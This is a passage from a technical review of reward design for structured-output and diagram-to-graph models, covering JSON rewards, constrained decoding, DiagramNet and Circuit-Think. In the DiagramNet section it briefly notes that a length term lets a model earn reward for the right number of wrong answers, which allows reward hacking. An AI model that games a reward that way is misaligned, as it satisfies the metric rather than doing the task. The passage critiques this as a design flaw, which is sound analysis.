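Each form reward mainly affected the property it measured. Without the structure part, the model still wrote valid JSON but often left out required fields. Content accuracy, which combines word overlap with ratings from GPT-4, never changed by more than 1.5 points. The ablation has no run without the correctness part, so it doesn't measure that part's contribution. The structural measure also has a weakness, since it must credit some text that a JSON parser rejects. In the second row, 85.2% of outputs count as structurally accurate, but only 68.3% parse.

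Hu and Wu found that the model learned syntax in the first 100 of 250 training steps, then improved its content more gradually. They call this an "emergent curriculum", but their reward weights also favour syntax over content. Leaving aside format and length, a recipe that parses and has every field but entirely wrong content earns 2.0, while one with perfect content and every field name but a missing bracket earns at most 1.5. A run with equal or reversed weights would show whether the model still learns syntax first.

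Most of the outputs that still failed after training were valid JSON with wrong values, whereas 65% of the SFT model's failed outputs had invented fields or unclosed brackets.

### SO-Bench: form improves more than content

Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SO-Bench*, a project at Apple, tested a reward that makes credit for content depend on form. Their model receives an image, a schema and a request, and has to fill in the schema from the image. The reward for output $O$ with reference $G$ is

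$$R(O,G)=\begin{cases}-0.1 & \text{if } O \text{ is not valid JSON}\\ \alpha\cdot \text{FMA}(O,G)^2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

FMA is field-match accuracy, the share of reference fields that the output reproduces. The multiplier $\alpha$ is 1.0 if the output satisfies the schema and 0.8 if it doesn't. The team trained an internal 3-billion-parameter model on 14,000 examples, once with this reward and once with SFT. They also used the reward to train a model that had already undergone SFT on 50,000 other examples.

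| Training | Satisfies schema | Fields matched | Whole output matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 58.7% | 45.6% | 4.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, 14,000 examples | 72.0% | 47.1% | 4.9% |
| SFT, 14,000 examples | 81.3% | 54.9% | 6.5% |
| SFT, 50,000 examples | 85.8% | 56.5% | 7.1% |
| SFT, 50,000, then reinforcement learning | 86.6% | 56.9% | 6.9% |

Reinforcement learning raised schema compliance by 13.3 points but field matching by only 1.5. SFT on the same examples raised both more, and adding reinforcement learning after SFT changed little. Feng and colleagues conjecture that the 3B model's ability is capped, so it learns less from its own attempts than from the stronger models' answers used as SFT examples.

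The reward formula may also have contributed. An output at the baseline's average, with 45.6% of fields right, earns 0.166 if it breaks the schema and 0.208 if it satisfies it. An output that breaks the schema would need 51% of fields right to earn the same 0.208. Because the formula squares the field match, each extra correct field also adds less reward when few fields are right, as they were when this model started training. The team didn't compare other reward formulas and left better reward design to future work.

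They also acknowledge that field-match accuracy mainly measures recall. Extra fields don't lower the score, just as extra edges don't lower edge recall, but the model can lose the 1.0 multiplier if the schema forbids the extra fields.

### Length as a stand-in for structure

Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025), in *Think Inside the JSON*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to turn manufacturing records into JSON. Their main reward averages two numbers:

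$$r=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{matching fields}}{\text{all distinct fields}}+\frac{\min(\ell,\ell^*)}{\max(\ell,\ell^*)}\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the length of the output and $\ell^*$ the length of the reference. The length term is meant to measure completeness, but an output of the right length earns half the maximum reward even if every value is wrong.

The other half also measures connections poorly, because the algorithm compares each top-level field as a whole. The example graph has two such fields, `nodes` and `edges`. If one edge is reversed, the node list still matches but the edge list doesn't, and the length is right, so the reward is 0.75, which the program rounds to 0.8. If all five edges are wrong, the reward is the same. Edge F1 would give 0.8 in the first case and 0 in the second.

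The finished model matched 62.4% of fields on average in a test of about 6,500 records, compared with 41.4% for DeepSeek-R1 and 42.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. However, it also went through supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 worked examples after the reinforcement learning. The comparison includes no version without that stage, so it is weak evidence that the reward helped.

### Constrained decoding

Developers can also guarantee form without any training. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Constrained decoding sets the probability of tokens that would break the format to zero and rescales the rest:

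$$P_C(s_t)=\frac{P(s_t)\,\mathbf{1}[s_t\in V_C]}{\sum_{s\in V_C}P(s)}$$

$V_C$ is the set of tokens allowed at that point. Suppose a price field must hold a number, and the model assigns 60% probability to a quotation mark and 40% to the digit 4. The mask removes the quotation mark, and the probability of 4 rises to 100%.

*Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a fast way to find the allowed tokens. It converts the format into a finite-state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them as characters arrive. For a decimal-number pattern, the machine always blocks the letter A, and it blocks a decimal point after ".2" but not after "1". The program remembers only the current state, so it never rereads the text. The guarantee covers only the schema rules that the software supports. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) tested six existing tools on 10,000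 real schemas and found gaps.

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested two such tools, Outlines and XGrammar, on five small models and 14 tasks. Without them, 79% to 100% of outputs satisfied the schema, depending on the model. With either tool, all outputs did, and two models that had written prices as text wrote them as correct numbers. But one task required two function calls, a web search and an email, and the smallest model wrote only the search, with or without constraints. The schema required at least one call, so the output was valid, and a graph with a missing edge would pass a schema check in the same way.

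Researchers disagree about whether masking can make the content worse. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model 200 requests to schedule meetings. All the outputs were valid whether Ray enforced the schema or only described it in the prompt, but enforcement cut the share of correct ones from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the new errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

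Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, blame such losses mainly on differences in prompts and output formats. They prove that if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the correct answer satisfies the constraint, masking can't lower that answer's probability. In one of their tests on Qwen3-1.7B, with the same reasoning in both conditions, masking the final answer raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1%.

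However, the proof applies to one exact text, and the same JSON object can be written with its fields in several orders. Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to a correct object in the model's usual field order, 2% to the same object in the schema's order, and 8% to a wrong object in the schema's order. If the mask allows only the schema's order, the probability of the correct text in that order rises from 2% to 20%, as proved, but the total probability of a correct answer falls from 92% to 20%. This could explain some of Ray's result, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

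When constrained decoding is available, speed is a weak reason to train for form. Hu and Wu measured a sixfold slowdown with Outlines, but Chavan found a speed loss of only 9% to 13% on four of the five models, and less than 4% with XGrammar. Constrained decoding also adapts to a new schema immediately, whereas Hu and Wu warn that their trained model may need retraining. Reinforcement learning can help more with content. In Hu and Wu's tests, content accuracy was 80.0% after SFT, 79.5% with Outlines and 84.5% after reinforcement learning with all five rewards.

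### How far form reaches into relations

A schema can enforce a few constraints on connections, such as limiting edges to known node names, forbidding duplicates and requiring a minimum number of edges. When nesting represents a relation, such as a part inside an assembly, the schema can also require every part to have a parent, but it can't determine whether the model chose the right one.

A form reward also stops providing a training signal once the model has learned the form. If every output in a GRPO group is valid, the validity term is the same for all of them and cancels out of the advantages, so any further learning has to come from a score that compares content. *Vector Map as Language* (2026), which trains models to write maps as JSON, therefore uses parsing as a gate and scores content and geometry separately.

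In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) found that a 14-billion-parameter model chose the correct function and argument names for 91.5% of Spanish requests, but only 32.3% of its calls were fully correct, often because it wrote the values in English. GRPO with a coarse reward for whole calls raised this to 43.3%. A reward that scored each argument's value raised it to 55.3%, although another comparison in the same paper lists 66.9% for GRPO with that reward. SFT reached 67.4%, but the model's score on English mathematics problems fell by 8.6 points, compared with only 0.4 under GRPO.

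## Block diagrams of chips: DiagramNet

A block diagram shows a chip's main parts, such as processors, memory controllers and signal converters, and the paths that signals take between them. A schema can guarantee that a model's output has the right format, but not that the model followed the arrows correctly. Lou and colleagues, at Peking University and other Chinese universities, therefore rewarded the model for identifying the connections correctly. This topology-consistency reinforcement learning is the second of three training phases in their *DiagramNet* project.

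### The task and the data

Block diagrams have no standard set of symbols, unlike transistor schematics. Two papers may draw the same part differently, some diagrams leave out arrowheads, and many don't show whether crossing lines connect.

The project uses 1,000 diagrams from conference and journal papers, released as part of the 2025 EDA Elite Challenge, a Chinese contest in chip-design software. The annotations include 10,977 connections (about 11 per diagram) and 15,515 questions with worked answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the connection labels, and experts corrected them.

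The test comes from the same contest and has 100 difficult diagrams that don't appear in the training data. Task 1 has three scores: finding the components (S1), counting each component's outputs (S2) and identifying where those outputs go (S3). Task 2 asks 80 questions about circuits. The contest combines the scores as follows:

$$\text{Task 1}=0.4\,S_1+0.2\,S_2+0.4\,S_3\qquad \text{Overall}=0.6\,\text{Task 1}+0.4\,\text{Task 2}$$

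### One component at a time

Lou and colleagues first asked models for the components, their positions and all the connections in a single response, which worked badly on dense diagrams. They then split the task into steps. A small detector, YOLOv11-nano, draws a box around each component, and a program sorts the boxes from left to right and top to bottom. A vision-language model with 3 billion parameters then receives the whole diagram and lists the outgoing connections of one component. The program repeats this step for every component and merges the answers into a directed graph.

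For the five-node example from the earlier sections (A→B, B→C, B→D, C→E and D→E), the model would answer five questions. The correct answer is C and D for B, and an empty list for E.

The reward for each of these answers is

$$R_{\text{conn}}=\alpha\,F_1(P,G)+(1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{len}}$$

$P$ is the predicted set of targets for one component and $G$ is the reference set. The length term $R_{\text{len}}$ encourages the model to list the right number of connections, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Lou and colleagues give neither the value of $\alpha$ nor the formula for the length term. The table shows the reward for four possible answers about B, assuming that the length term is the smaller count divided by the larger.

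| Answer for B | F1 | Length term | Reward if α = 0.8 | Reward if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, D (correct) | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| C, E | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| A, E | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

F1 alone gives a higher reward for leaving out the second target than for guessing it wrongly. The length term favours guessing, and under this assumption the wrong guess gets the higher total reward when $\alpha$ is below 0.75. The length term also rewards outputs with the right number of targets even when every target is wrong, which allows reward hacking. Because it rewards exactly what S2 measures, a rise in S2 partly reflects direct training on that quantity.

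The program scores each component's answer separately and never compares whole graphs. Suppose the model reverses D→E. Its answer for D is then empty and its answer for E is D, so both earn an F1 of 0, while the other three answers earn 1. The reward counts one misread arrow as two separate errors. If the model instead claims that the connection runs both ways, its answer for D earns full marks and only its answer for E loses credit. The reward also has no term for properties of the finished graph, such as whether a signal can get from A to E. "Topology consistency" here means agreement with a reference on one node's outgoing edges.

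Scoring small pieces makes it easier for the model to earn a useful reward. A model that gets each edge right 90% of the time would rarely write a perfect 40-edge graph, but would get both outputs of a two-output component right 81% of the time.

The same training phase also rewards the other subtasks. For localisation, the reward is the overlap (IoU) between the predicted box and the reference box. The detector finds the boxes when the finished system runs, but Lou and colleagues kept this reward so that the model would learn to look at the right part of the picture. For circuit questions, an answer earns 1 if it matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. The reward for listing the components is

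$$R_{\text{list}}=\beta_1 F_1+\beta_2 R_{\text{len}}+\beta_3\,\frac{\text{LCS}(A,B)}{\max(|A|,|B|)}$$

$A$ and $B$ are the predicted and reference lists, and LCS is the length of their longest common subsequence, the longest sequence of names that appears in both lists in the same order, possibly with gaps. If the reference is "A, B, C, D" and the model writes "B, A, C, D", the F1 is still 1 but the last fraction falls to 0.75. This encourages the model to follow the left-to-right, top-to-bottom order. Each subtask also has a reward for valid format.

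### Choosing hard examples

Training starts from a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B that other researchers had already trained with reinforcement learning on school science diagrams. Lou and colleagues first fine-tune this model on all four subtasks together. The reinforcement learning phase then uses only difficult examples, which they select by three criteria:

- **Unstable answers:** the model's predictions change when it answers the same question several times, or few of its attempts are correct.
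- **Unclear drawing:** the diagram has hidden or blurred symbols, unmarked crossings, or one icon with several meanings.
- **Dense wiring:** components have many inputs or outputs and their lines often cross.

Lou and colleagues don't name the reinforcement learning algorithm. If they used GRPO, which learns only from reward differences within a group of answers to the same prompt, unstable answers would be a better basis for selecting examples than difficulty alone. They also don't report how many examples they selected or what thresholds they used.

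The third phase adapts the model to particular tasks, mainly the circuit questions. It uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small additional matrices while the model's original weights stay fixed.

### What reinforcement learning added

The table shows the scores after each phase. S1 is 0.988 throughout because the detector doesn't change.

| Stage | S2 (output count) | S3 (connections) | Task 1 | Task 2 (questions) | Overall |
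|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.375 | 0.203 | 0.552 | 0.365 | 0.447 |
| Trained on science diagrams | 0.454 | 0.258 | 0.589 | 0.355 | 0.496 |
| After SFT | 0.736 | 0.594 | 0.780 | 0.355 | 0.610 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.807 | 0.725 | 0.847 | 0.355 | 0.650 |
| After LoRA | 0.828 | 0.735 | 0.855 | 0.395 | 0.671 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produced the largest gain in S3, 34 points. Reinforcement learning added another 13 points, removing about a third of the remaining error. It didn't change the score on circuit questions, even though those questions had their own reward. Lou and colleagues regard the unchanged score as a success, because small models easily get worse at one task when trained on another.

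A 13-point gain on 100 diagrams is probably too large to be an accident of the test set, but the experiment doesn't establish what caused it. The reinforcement learning phase introduced a new reward, extra training and a focus on hard examples all at once. Another round of SFT on the same hard examples might have produced some of the gain, but Lou and colleagues report no such run. They also don't compare their reward with plain F1 or exact match, so the value of the length term is unknown. They don't report repeated runs either, so we can't tell how much the result varies between them.

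### The headline comparisons

Lou and colleagues state in their conclusion that DiagramNet beats the contest winner by 22.4%, but their results table gives overall scores of 0.671 for DiagramNet and 0.665 for the winner. The 22.4% seems to be the difference between DiagramNet's score and the untrained Qwen model's (0.671 − 0.447). The 0.447 also looks wrong, since the contest formula gives 0.477 for the same entries.

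The winner reads connections better than DiagramNet, with an S3 of 0.777 against 0.735, and scores slightly higher on Task 1 (0.862 against 0.855). DiagramNet scores higher overall because of its 0.025 lead on Task 2, which amounts to about two questions out of 80.

The abstract also claims that DiagramNet scores more than twice as high as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Against Claude, this is true for Task 1 but not for the overall score (0.671 against 0.397). More importantly, the commercial models had to do everything in one response, while DiagramNet had the detector and the component-by-component questions. Many of the commercial models' failures were in drawing boxes. GPT-5's boxes often fell just short of the required overlap, and Gemini's sometimes had no height.

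In the same workflow as DiagramNet, the commercial models did much better.

| Model, with the workflow | S2 | S3 | Task 1 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.870 | 0.832 | 0.901 | 0.815 |
| DiagramNet-3B | 0.828 | 0.735 | 0.855 | 0.671 |
| GPT-5 | 0.582 | 0.555 | 0.733 | 0.722 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.486 | 0.314 | 0.618 | 0.551 |

Without any training on these diagrams, Gemini beat DiagramNet on every measure except component detection, where the two were almost equal. Gemini may have had a small advantage if the test labels, like the dataset's connection labels, began as its drafts. DiagramNet still read connections better than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which is a strong result for a 3-billion-parameter model, though all three commercial models date from 2025.

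### Remaining errors and a transfer test

Most of DiagramNet's remaining connection errors come from a small group of ambiguous diagrams. Unclear arrowheads lead the model to reverse edges, as it did between devices 3 and 4 in one example. Unmarked crossings lead it to add false connections, such as one from device 7 to device 17, and can also make it miss real ones. When one output splits into several branches, the model sometimes misses some of them. Crossings and branching were among the criteria for choosing hard examples, so the extra training on those examples reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. Some drawings may not contain enough information to determine the correct connections.

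Lou and colleagues also tested the model on AMSBench, a set of transistor-level schematics, after retraining only the detector on 60 of its images. Each task had 30 cases, so one case changes a score by about 0.03. In identifying connections, DiagramNet scored 0.500, compared with 0.233 for its base model. Netlistify, a system built for this kind of schematic, scored 0.433, two cases fewer than DiagramNet. Without the workflow, GPT-5 scored 0.530 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.670.

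On a second task, judging whether a connection exists, DiagramNet scored 0.667, the same as its starting model, while Gemini got every case right. The gain on the first task suggests that some skill at tracing connections carried over to a new kind of drawing. The test did not include a version trained only with SFT, so it can't show whether the skill came from reinforcement learning.

### Structure in drawing code and charts

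Other projects have models write code that redraws a picture, which makes it possible to reward structure without extracting a graph. Zeng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *DaVinci*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to turn scientific diagrams into TikZ, a drawing language for technical documents. After SFT on about 30,000 examples, they used GRPO with the reward

$$R=R_{\text{text}}+R_{\text{geom}}+R_{\text{img}}$$

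The text part matches labels and compares their positions. The geometry part pairs lines, rectangles and circles with those in the reference by position, size and orientation. The image part measures how similar the two pictures look. Code that doesn't compile gets the lowest possible score on all three.

None of these parts checks which boxes an arrow joins, so the reward doesn't measure topology directly. A model could lose very little reward for an arrow that stops at the wrong box if most of the arrow is in the right place. The reward can still encourage a faithful drawing, and often the right topology with it.

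Reinforcement learning raised the share of programs that compiled from 84.5% to 97.6%. In a separate comparison of rewards, adding the text and geometry parts to the image part raised the geometry score from 41.4 to 44.1 and the text score from 37.2 to 42.3. Human judges picked the best and worst of four drawings. They preferred DaVinci to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but clearly preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro to the other three.

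DaVinci also provides evidence on the ordering problem in SFT. TikZ commands can usually appear in many orders without changing the picture, and the original training programs followed no consistent order. Rewriting the programs in a logical drawing order raised the compile rate after SFT from 69.7% to 78.8%, and adding explanatory comments raised it to 84.5%. During reinforcement learning, the model's code became less similar to the reference code while most image scores improved.

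*Chart Specification* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2026) trained a model of the same size to turn pictures of charts into plotting code. Its reward has a "topology gate" that checks the chart type, the number of panels and their layout. If any of these is wrong, the output gets no credit for matching details such as axis ranges and data series. "Topology" here has a much looser meaning than a pattern of edges. The reward uses edge F1 only for charts that show networks, which make up 54 of the 3,996 training examples.

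The experiments include some comparisons that *DiagramNet* lacks. The table compares different training methods applied to the same model with about 3,000 examples. Detail accuracy, which covers properties such as text, layout and colour, comes from one benchmark, and text match comes from another.

| Training | Code runs | Detail accuracy | Text match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 52.1 | 47.1 |
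| SFT | 55.7% | 50.6 | 31.6 |
| Reward for format and running code only | 97.3% | 61.2 | 36.8 |
| Full reward without the gate | 86.7% | 73.6 | 43.3 |
| Full reward | 90.2% | 78.4 | 50.3 |

SFT on the same examples made the model worse, whereas in *DiagramNet* SFT produced most of the improvement. The result for format and running code resembles the findings on JSON, in that nearly all the programs ran but their text was less accurate than before training. Adding the gate raised detail accuracy by 4.8 points and text match by 7.0. The gain in detail accuracy is more convincing, because changing only the number of sampled outputs per prompt moved detail accuracy by at most 1.5 points but text match by up to 7.8.

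### Later results on reading diagrams

Two later projects help separate the effect of asking about one component at a time from the effect of reinforcement learning. *TopoAgent* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses prompting alone to extract graphs from 180 real diagrams, mostly food webs and computer networks. It also predicts each node's outgoing connections separately. Without this step, edge F1 fell from 45.8% to 39.4% on the food-web group and from 58.1% to 49.3% on the networks, mainly because the system missed more edges.

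The same team published *Knossos and Ariadne* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026). Knossos is a set of 19,200 synthetic diagrams, and Ariadne is a method that first lists the nodes and then predicts outgoing edges for about three nodes at a time. The team trained Ariadne with SFT only and compared it with models that write the whole graph at once.

| Model | Edge F1, whole graph at once | Edge F1, in stages |
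|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 46.1% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after SFT | 80.0% | 91.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 81.1% | 77.1% |

Working in stages helped the trained 8-billion-parameter model most and made GPT-5.6 worse. A workflow like DiagramNet's may therefore be less useful with newer commercial models than it was with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Drawing boxes also seems to be less of an obstacle now. On a sample of Knossos diagrams, GPT-5.6 placed 93.7% of boxes with at least 50% overlap, although these synthetic diagrams may be easier than those in chip papers.

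Connections (edges) are still harder to identify than components (nodes). In Knossos, GPT-5.6 had an F1 of 96.8% for nodes and 81.1% for edges, and Claude Opus 5 had 97.4% and 70.4%.

The commercial models also did better on real diagrams that Ariadne had not trained on. On 162 of the *TopoAgent* project's diagrams, Claude Opus 5 had the highest edge F1 on food webs (81.2%, against 73.4% for the better of Ariadne's two versions), and GPT-5.6 had the highest on networks (68.7%, against 55.6%).

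The other version had difficulty partly because it made mistakes in naming the nodes. Its average edge F1 on these diagrams was 60.9% with its own list of nodes, 67.3% with a list from the same model before training, and 78.2% with a perfect list. Training on synthetic diagrams had made the model worse at recognising nodes in real ones, and a reward for connections can't make up for a component missing from the list.

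## Circuit drawings to netlists: Circuit-Think

DiagramNet's connections run between whole components. A transistor schematic needs more detail, because a transistor has separate terminals (gate, drain and source), and moving a wire from one to another changes the circuit. Circuit-Think, presented at AAAI 2026, trains a model to record the connection at each terminal. It also rewards the model for writing a netlist that agrees with its reasoning.

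### What a netlist records

Circuit-Think writes netlists in the SPICE format, in which devices are connected if their lines share a node name. For example, the line `R3 vcc intc 10k`, from the manual of the open-source simulator Ngspice, describes a 10-kilohm resistor, R3, between the nodes `vcc` and `intc`.

The names themselves are arbitrary. According to LTspice's *General Structure and Conventions*, a node name can be any string of characters, except that `0` always means ground. This is the two-transistor circuit from the opening section in Circuit-Think's simplified format, with the transistors listed first:

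```
M1   node4 node3 node5 NMOS
M2   node2 node3 node1 PMOS
Vin  node4 0
Vout node3 0
VDD  node1 0
Vb   node2 0
GND  node5 0
```

A transistor line lists the nodes at the gate, drain and source, in that order. Replacing `node4` with `input` on both the Vin line and the M1 line leaves the circuit unchanged, but replacing it on only one of them disconnects the input.

Jiang and colleagues list six connections for this circuit. M2's source connects to the supply (VDD), its gate to the bias voltage (Vb) and its drain to the output (Vout). M1's gate connects to the input (Vin) and its source to ground. The sixth connection joins the two drains.

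### Ports, devices, connections

The dataset has 3,100 pairs of images and netlists, including 600 for testing. A detector marked the components, and human experts worked out the connections. The base model is Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters. It goes through two rounds of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 1,000 examples, then 200 steps of reinforcement learning on all 2,500 training examples.

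Before writing a netlist, the model has to reason in a fixed order. It lists the ports with their positions, then the devices with their types and positions, and finally the terminals that share each node. For the example, the last list includes `node4: [M1.G, Vin]`, which means M1's gate is connected to the input.

The total reward has four parts:

$$R = 0.2\,R_{\text{think}} + 0.4\,R_{\text{answer}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{logic}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}}$$

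The format part is 1 if the output has all the required sections and 0 otherwise. The reasoning part, $R_{\text{think}}$, scores the three steps against the reference. The port and device steps each get 0.5 for correct names and types, and another 0.5 if the predicted boxes overlap the reference boxes by at least half on average. The connection step gets up to 1 for a list that matches the reference.

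If a step's score falls below a threshold, the later steps earn nothing, so a model can't earn reward for connections after misidentifying the ports. The threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.8 during training. But if each half-point is all or nothing, as the description suggests, a step can only score 0, 0.5 or 1. In that case, raising the threshold makes almost no difference, and a model that names every port correctly but draws the boxes badly can lose the reward for all later steps.

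### Two graph checks

The netlist accuracy part compares the answer with the reference:

$$R_{\text{answer}}=\frac{2\,|C_{\text{gt}}\cap C_{\text{pred}}|}{|C_{\text{gt}}|+|C_{\text{pred}}|}$$

$C_{\text{gt}}$ is the set of connections in the reference, and $C_{\text{pred}}$ is the set in the model's netlist. This is the Dice coefficient, which equals edge F1.

The graph-consistency part, $R_{\text{logic}}$, compares the netlist with the connections the model listed in its reasoning. The two texts may number their nodes differently, so the program matches nodes by what they connect to.

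The printed formula for this part seems to be wrong. It divides the number of matching edge pairs by the number of possible pairs, so two identical graphs with six edges would score 6/36, or 0.17, instead of 1. Jiang and colleagues measure the same agreement with the Jaccard index in their tests, and the calculation below also uses that index.

In the example circuit, M1's gate receives the input and M2's gate receives the bias voltage, Vb. The circuit looks like an inverter, in which both gates receive the input, and in Jiang and colleagues' illustration, a model trained with ordinary GRPO mistakes it for one. The totals in the table are for a model that gets everything right except possibly M1's gate, which it may wrongly connect to Vb in the reasoning, the netlist or both. They assume that the reasoning score is the average of its three steps and that the connection step earns either full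 credit or none.

| M1's gate in the reasoning | M1's gate in the netlist | Netlist against reference | Reasoning against netlist | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vin (correct) | Vin (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vin (correct) | Vb | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Vb | Vb | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Vb | Vin (correct) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

In the second row, the model reads the drawing correctly but makes a mistake in the netlist, and both checks detect it. In the third row, it misreads the drawing and copies the error into the netlist, so only the comparisons with the reference detect it. In the last row, the reasoning is wrong but the netlist is right. A reward based only on the answer would give that output full marks, which Jiang and colleagues wanted to avoid. With their weights, it earns no more than the output with correct reasoning and a wrong netlist.

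### Hints for low-scoring outputs

Early in training, the model rarely writes a good netlist. When rewards are low, the training program therefore shows the model the reference netlist and asks it to work out the reasoning that leads there. An output with a reward $R$ of 0.7 or less then gets an adjusted reward:

$$\hat R = R + 0.6\cdot\frac{\max(0,\;R_{\text{hint}}-R)}{1-R+\epsilon}$$

$R_{\text{hint}}$ is the reward for the attempt with the hint, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The fraction is the share of the missing reward that the hint recovers. If an output scores 0.4 and the hinted attempt scores 0.7, the hint recovers half of the missing 0.6, so the bonus is 0.3 and the adjusted reward is 0.7.

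This formula has two odd consequences. First, an output that scores 0.6 gets an adjusted reward of 1.2 if its hinted attempt is perfect, which is more than a perfect unaided output gets. According to the text, hints apply when all rewards are low. If that means all the outputs for one drawing, these two outputs would never be compared, but the formula doesn't include this condition. Second, if every hinted attempt in a group is perfect, every output gets the same bonus of 0.6, which cancels out of the advantages, so the hints add no training signal.

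### What the ablations isolate

Jiang and colleagues measure netlist accuracy as the average Jaccard index between the predicted and reference netlists. The full system scores 73.27%, but they don't report the share of circuits it gets completely right. A netlist with M1's gate on the wrong node scores 71% by this measure, so an average of 73% could mean that most netlists contain an error.

The table shows what happened when they removed parts of the system.

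| Version | Netlist accuracy | Agreement between reasoning and netlist |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 73.27% | 85.76% |
| Without hints | 65.76% | 70.10% |
| Without the graph-consistency reward | 63.25% | not reported |
| Reasoning reward for ports and devices only | 48.13% | 63.82% |
| No reward for any reasoning step | 45.76% | 41.45% |
| Without step-by-step reasoning | 35.38% | not reported |

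The graph-consistency reward added 10 points of accuracy. The reward for listing the right connections in the reasoning, which compares the reasoning with the reference, added 25. Checking the topology against a correct answer at an earlier stage therefore seems to help more than checking that the model's output is consistent with itself. The consistency reward can help carry the correct connections over to the netlist. But with the consistency reward and no reward for the reasoning steps, accuracy was only 45.76%, so rewarding consistency does not replace checking the reasoning.

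Removing step-by-step reasoning produced the lowest accuracy, but it also removed the list of connections that the program grades and compares with the netlist. This may also explain why accuracy fell to 39.21% when Jiang and colleagues removed the format requirements.

The threshold makes another ablation hard to interpret. Accuracy fell to 49.91% without the bounding boxes and to 47.13% without the component types. Jiang and colleagues conclude that both kinds of information are important for understanding a circuit. But with one of them removed, the port step may score at most 0.5, too little to pass the threshold. The model would then never receive the connection reward, and both results are close to the 48.13% for the version without that reward. Jiang and colleagues don't say whether they adjusted the scores to prevent this.

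### The 200-step comparison

A separate table compares training methods on the same base model. TGRL (Trajectory-Guided Reinforcement Learning) is the name for Circuit-Think's method.

| Method | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 37.13% | 36.85% | 34.78% |
| GRPO | 35.94% | 37.02% | 40.23% |
| TGRL | 38.73% | 47.51% | 60.17% |

SFT became slightly worse with more training, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. TGRL finished 20 points ahead of GRPO, although both calculate advantages within a group and their update rules are nearly the same. They differ mainly in the reward and the hints. The GRPO baseline's reward formula isn't given, so the comparison can't show how GRPO would perform with the four-part reward and no hints. The closest test of that is the ablation without hints, which reached 65.76%.

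The 60.17% in this table is about 13 points below the full system's 73.27%, although both involve 200 steps of TGRL on the same dataset. Jiang and colleagues don't explain the gap. The methods in this comparison may have started from the original model, while the full system went through an SFT warm-up first. If so, the warm-up would account for the gap, but they don't report a test of this, so readers shouldn't treat the two figures as results for the same system.

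On the project's own test set, GPT-4o scored 39.08%, 34 points below Circuit-Think. On AMSNet, a public dataset, Circuit-Think scored 69.32% and GPT-4o 53.83%. The smaller gap on outside data suggests that part of Circuit-Think's advantage comes from training on drawings similar to those in the project's test set. The best competitor on AMSNet was Auto-SPICE, which combines a component detector with GPT-4o and scored 58.90%.

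Jiang and colleagues also gave four commercial and open models Circuit-Think's netlists along with the drawings. This improved 23 of 24 scores on a set of circuit questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for identifying connections rose from 67% to 78%. Errors in a netlist can still lower accuracy. *SPARC* (2026), a system of several agents that answers circuit questions by writing simulator programs, scored 17.8 points lower on one benchmark and 30.7 points lower on another when it used automatically extracted netlists instead of correct ones.

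### Newer models on drawings and netlists

GPT-4o is now an old comparison, but later general-purpose models still have trouble with circuit drawings. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CAD*, tested four of them on 122 noisy schematics, using a score based on the graph edit cost $K$ between the predicted and correct connections:

$$S=\frac{1}{\log_{10}(10+K)}$$

A perfect graph scores 1. Gemini 3 Flash Preview averaged 0.66, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.61, and Image2Net, a specialised parser, averaged 0.81. These averages correspond to edit costs of roughly 23, 34 and 7 respectively. Common errors included reading crossings as junctions and miscounting parallel transistors. Although Gemini's graphs were less accurate than Image2Net's, Gemini named the type of circuit correctly in 96% of cases, compared with 69% for Image2Net.

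Circuit boards are harder still. *PCBnet* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 300 real board designs, with an average of over 150 components each. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro each recovered fewer than 10% of the connections between pins. A pipeline with separate networks for components, text and wires recovered 84.47%. It finds connections by checking which pins touch which wires, and uses language models only to correct misread labels. A topology reward would do little for a model that starts below 10%, unless it gives credit for very partial answers or the task is split into smaller pieces.

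Models are more reliable when they already have the netlist, but only for some tasks. The table gives pass rates from the NetlistBench tests by Ma and colleagues. The first column of results covers six models with reasoning turned off, and the last two columns show how reasoning affects one of those models.

| Task | Six models, no reasoning | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no reasoning | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning |
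|---|---|---|---|
| List a device's nodes in order | 99–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Remove a device | 97–100% | 100% | 100% |
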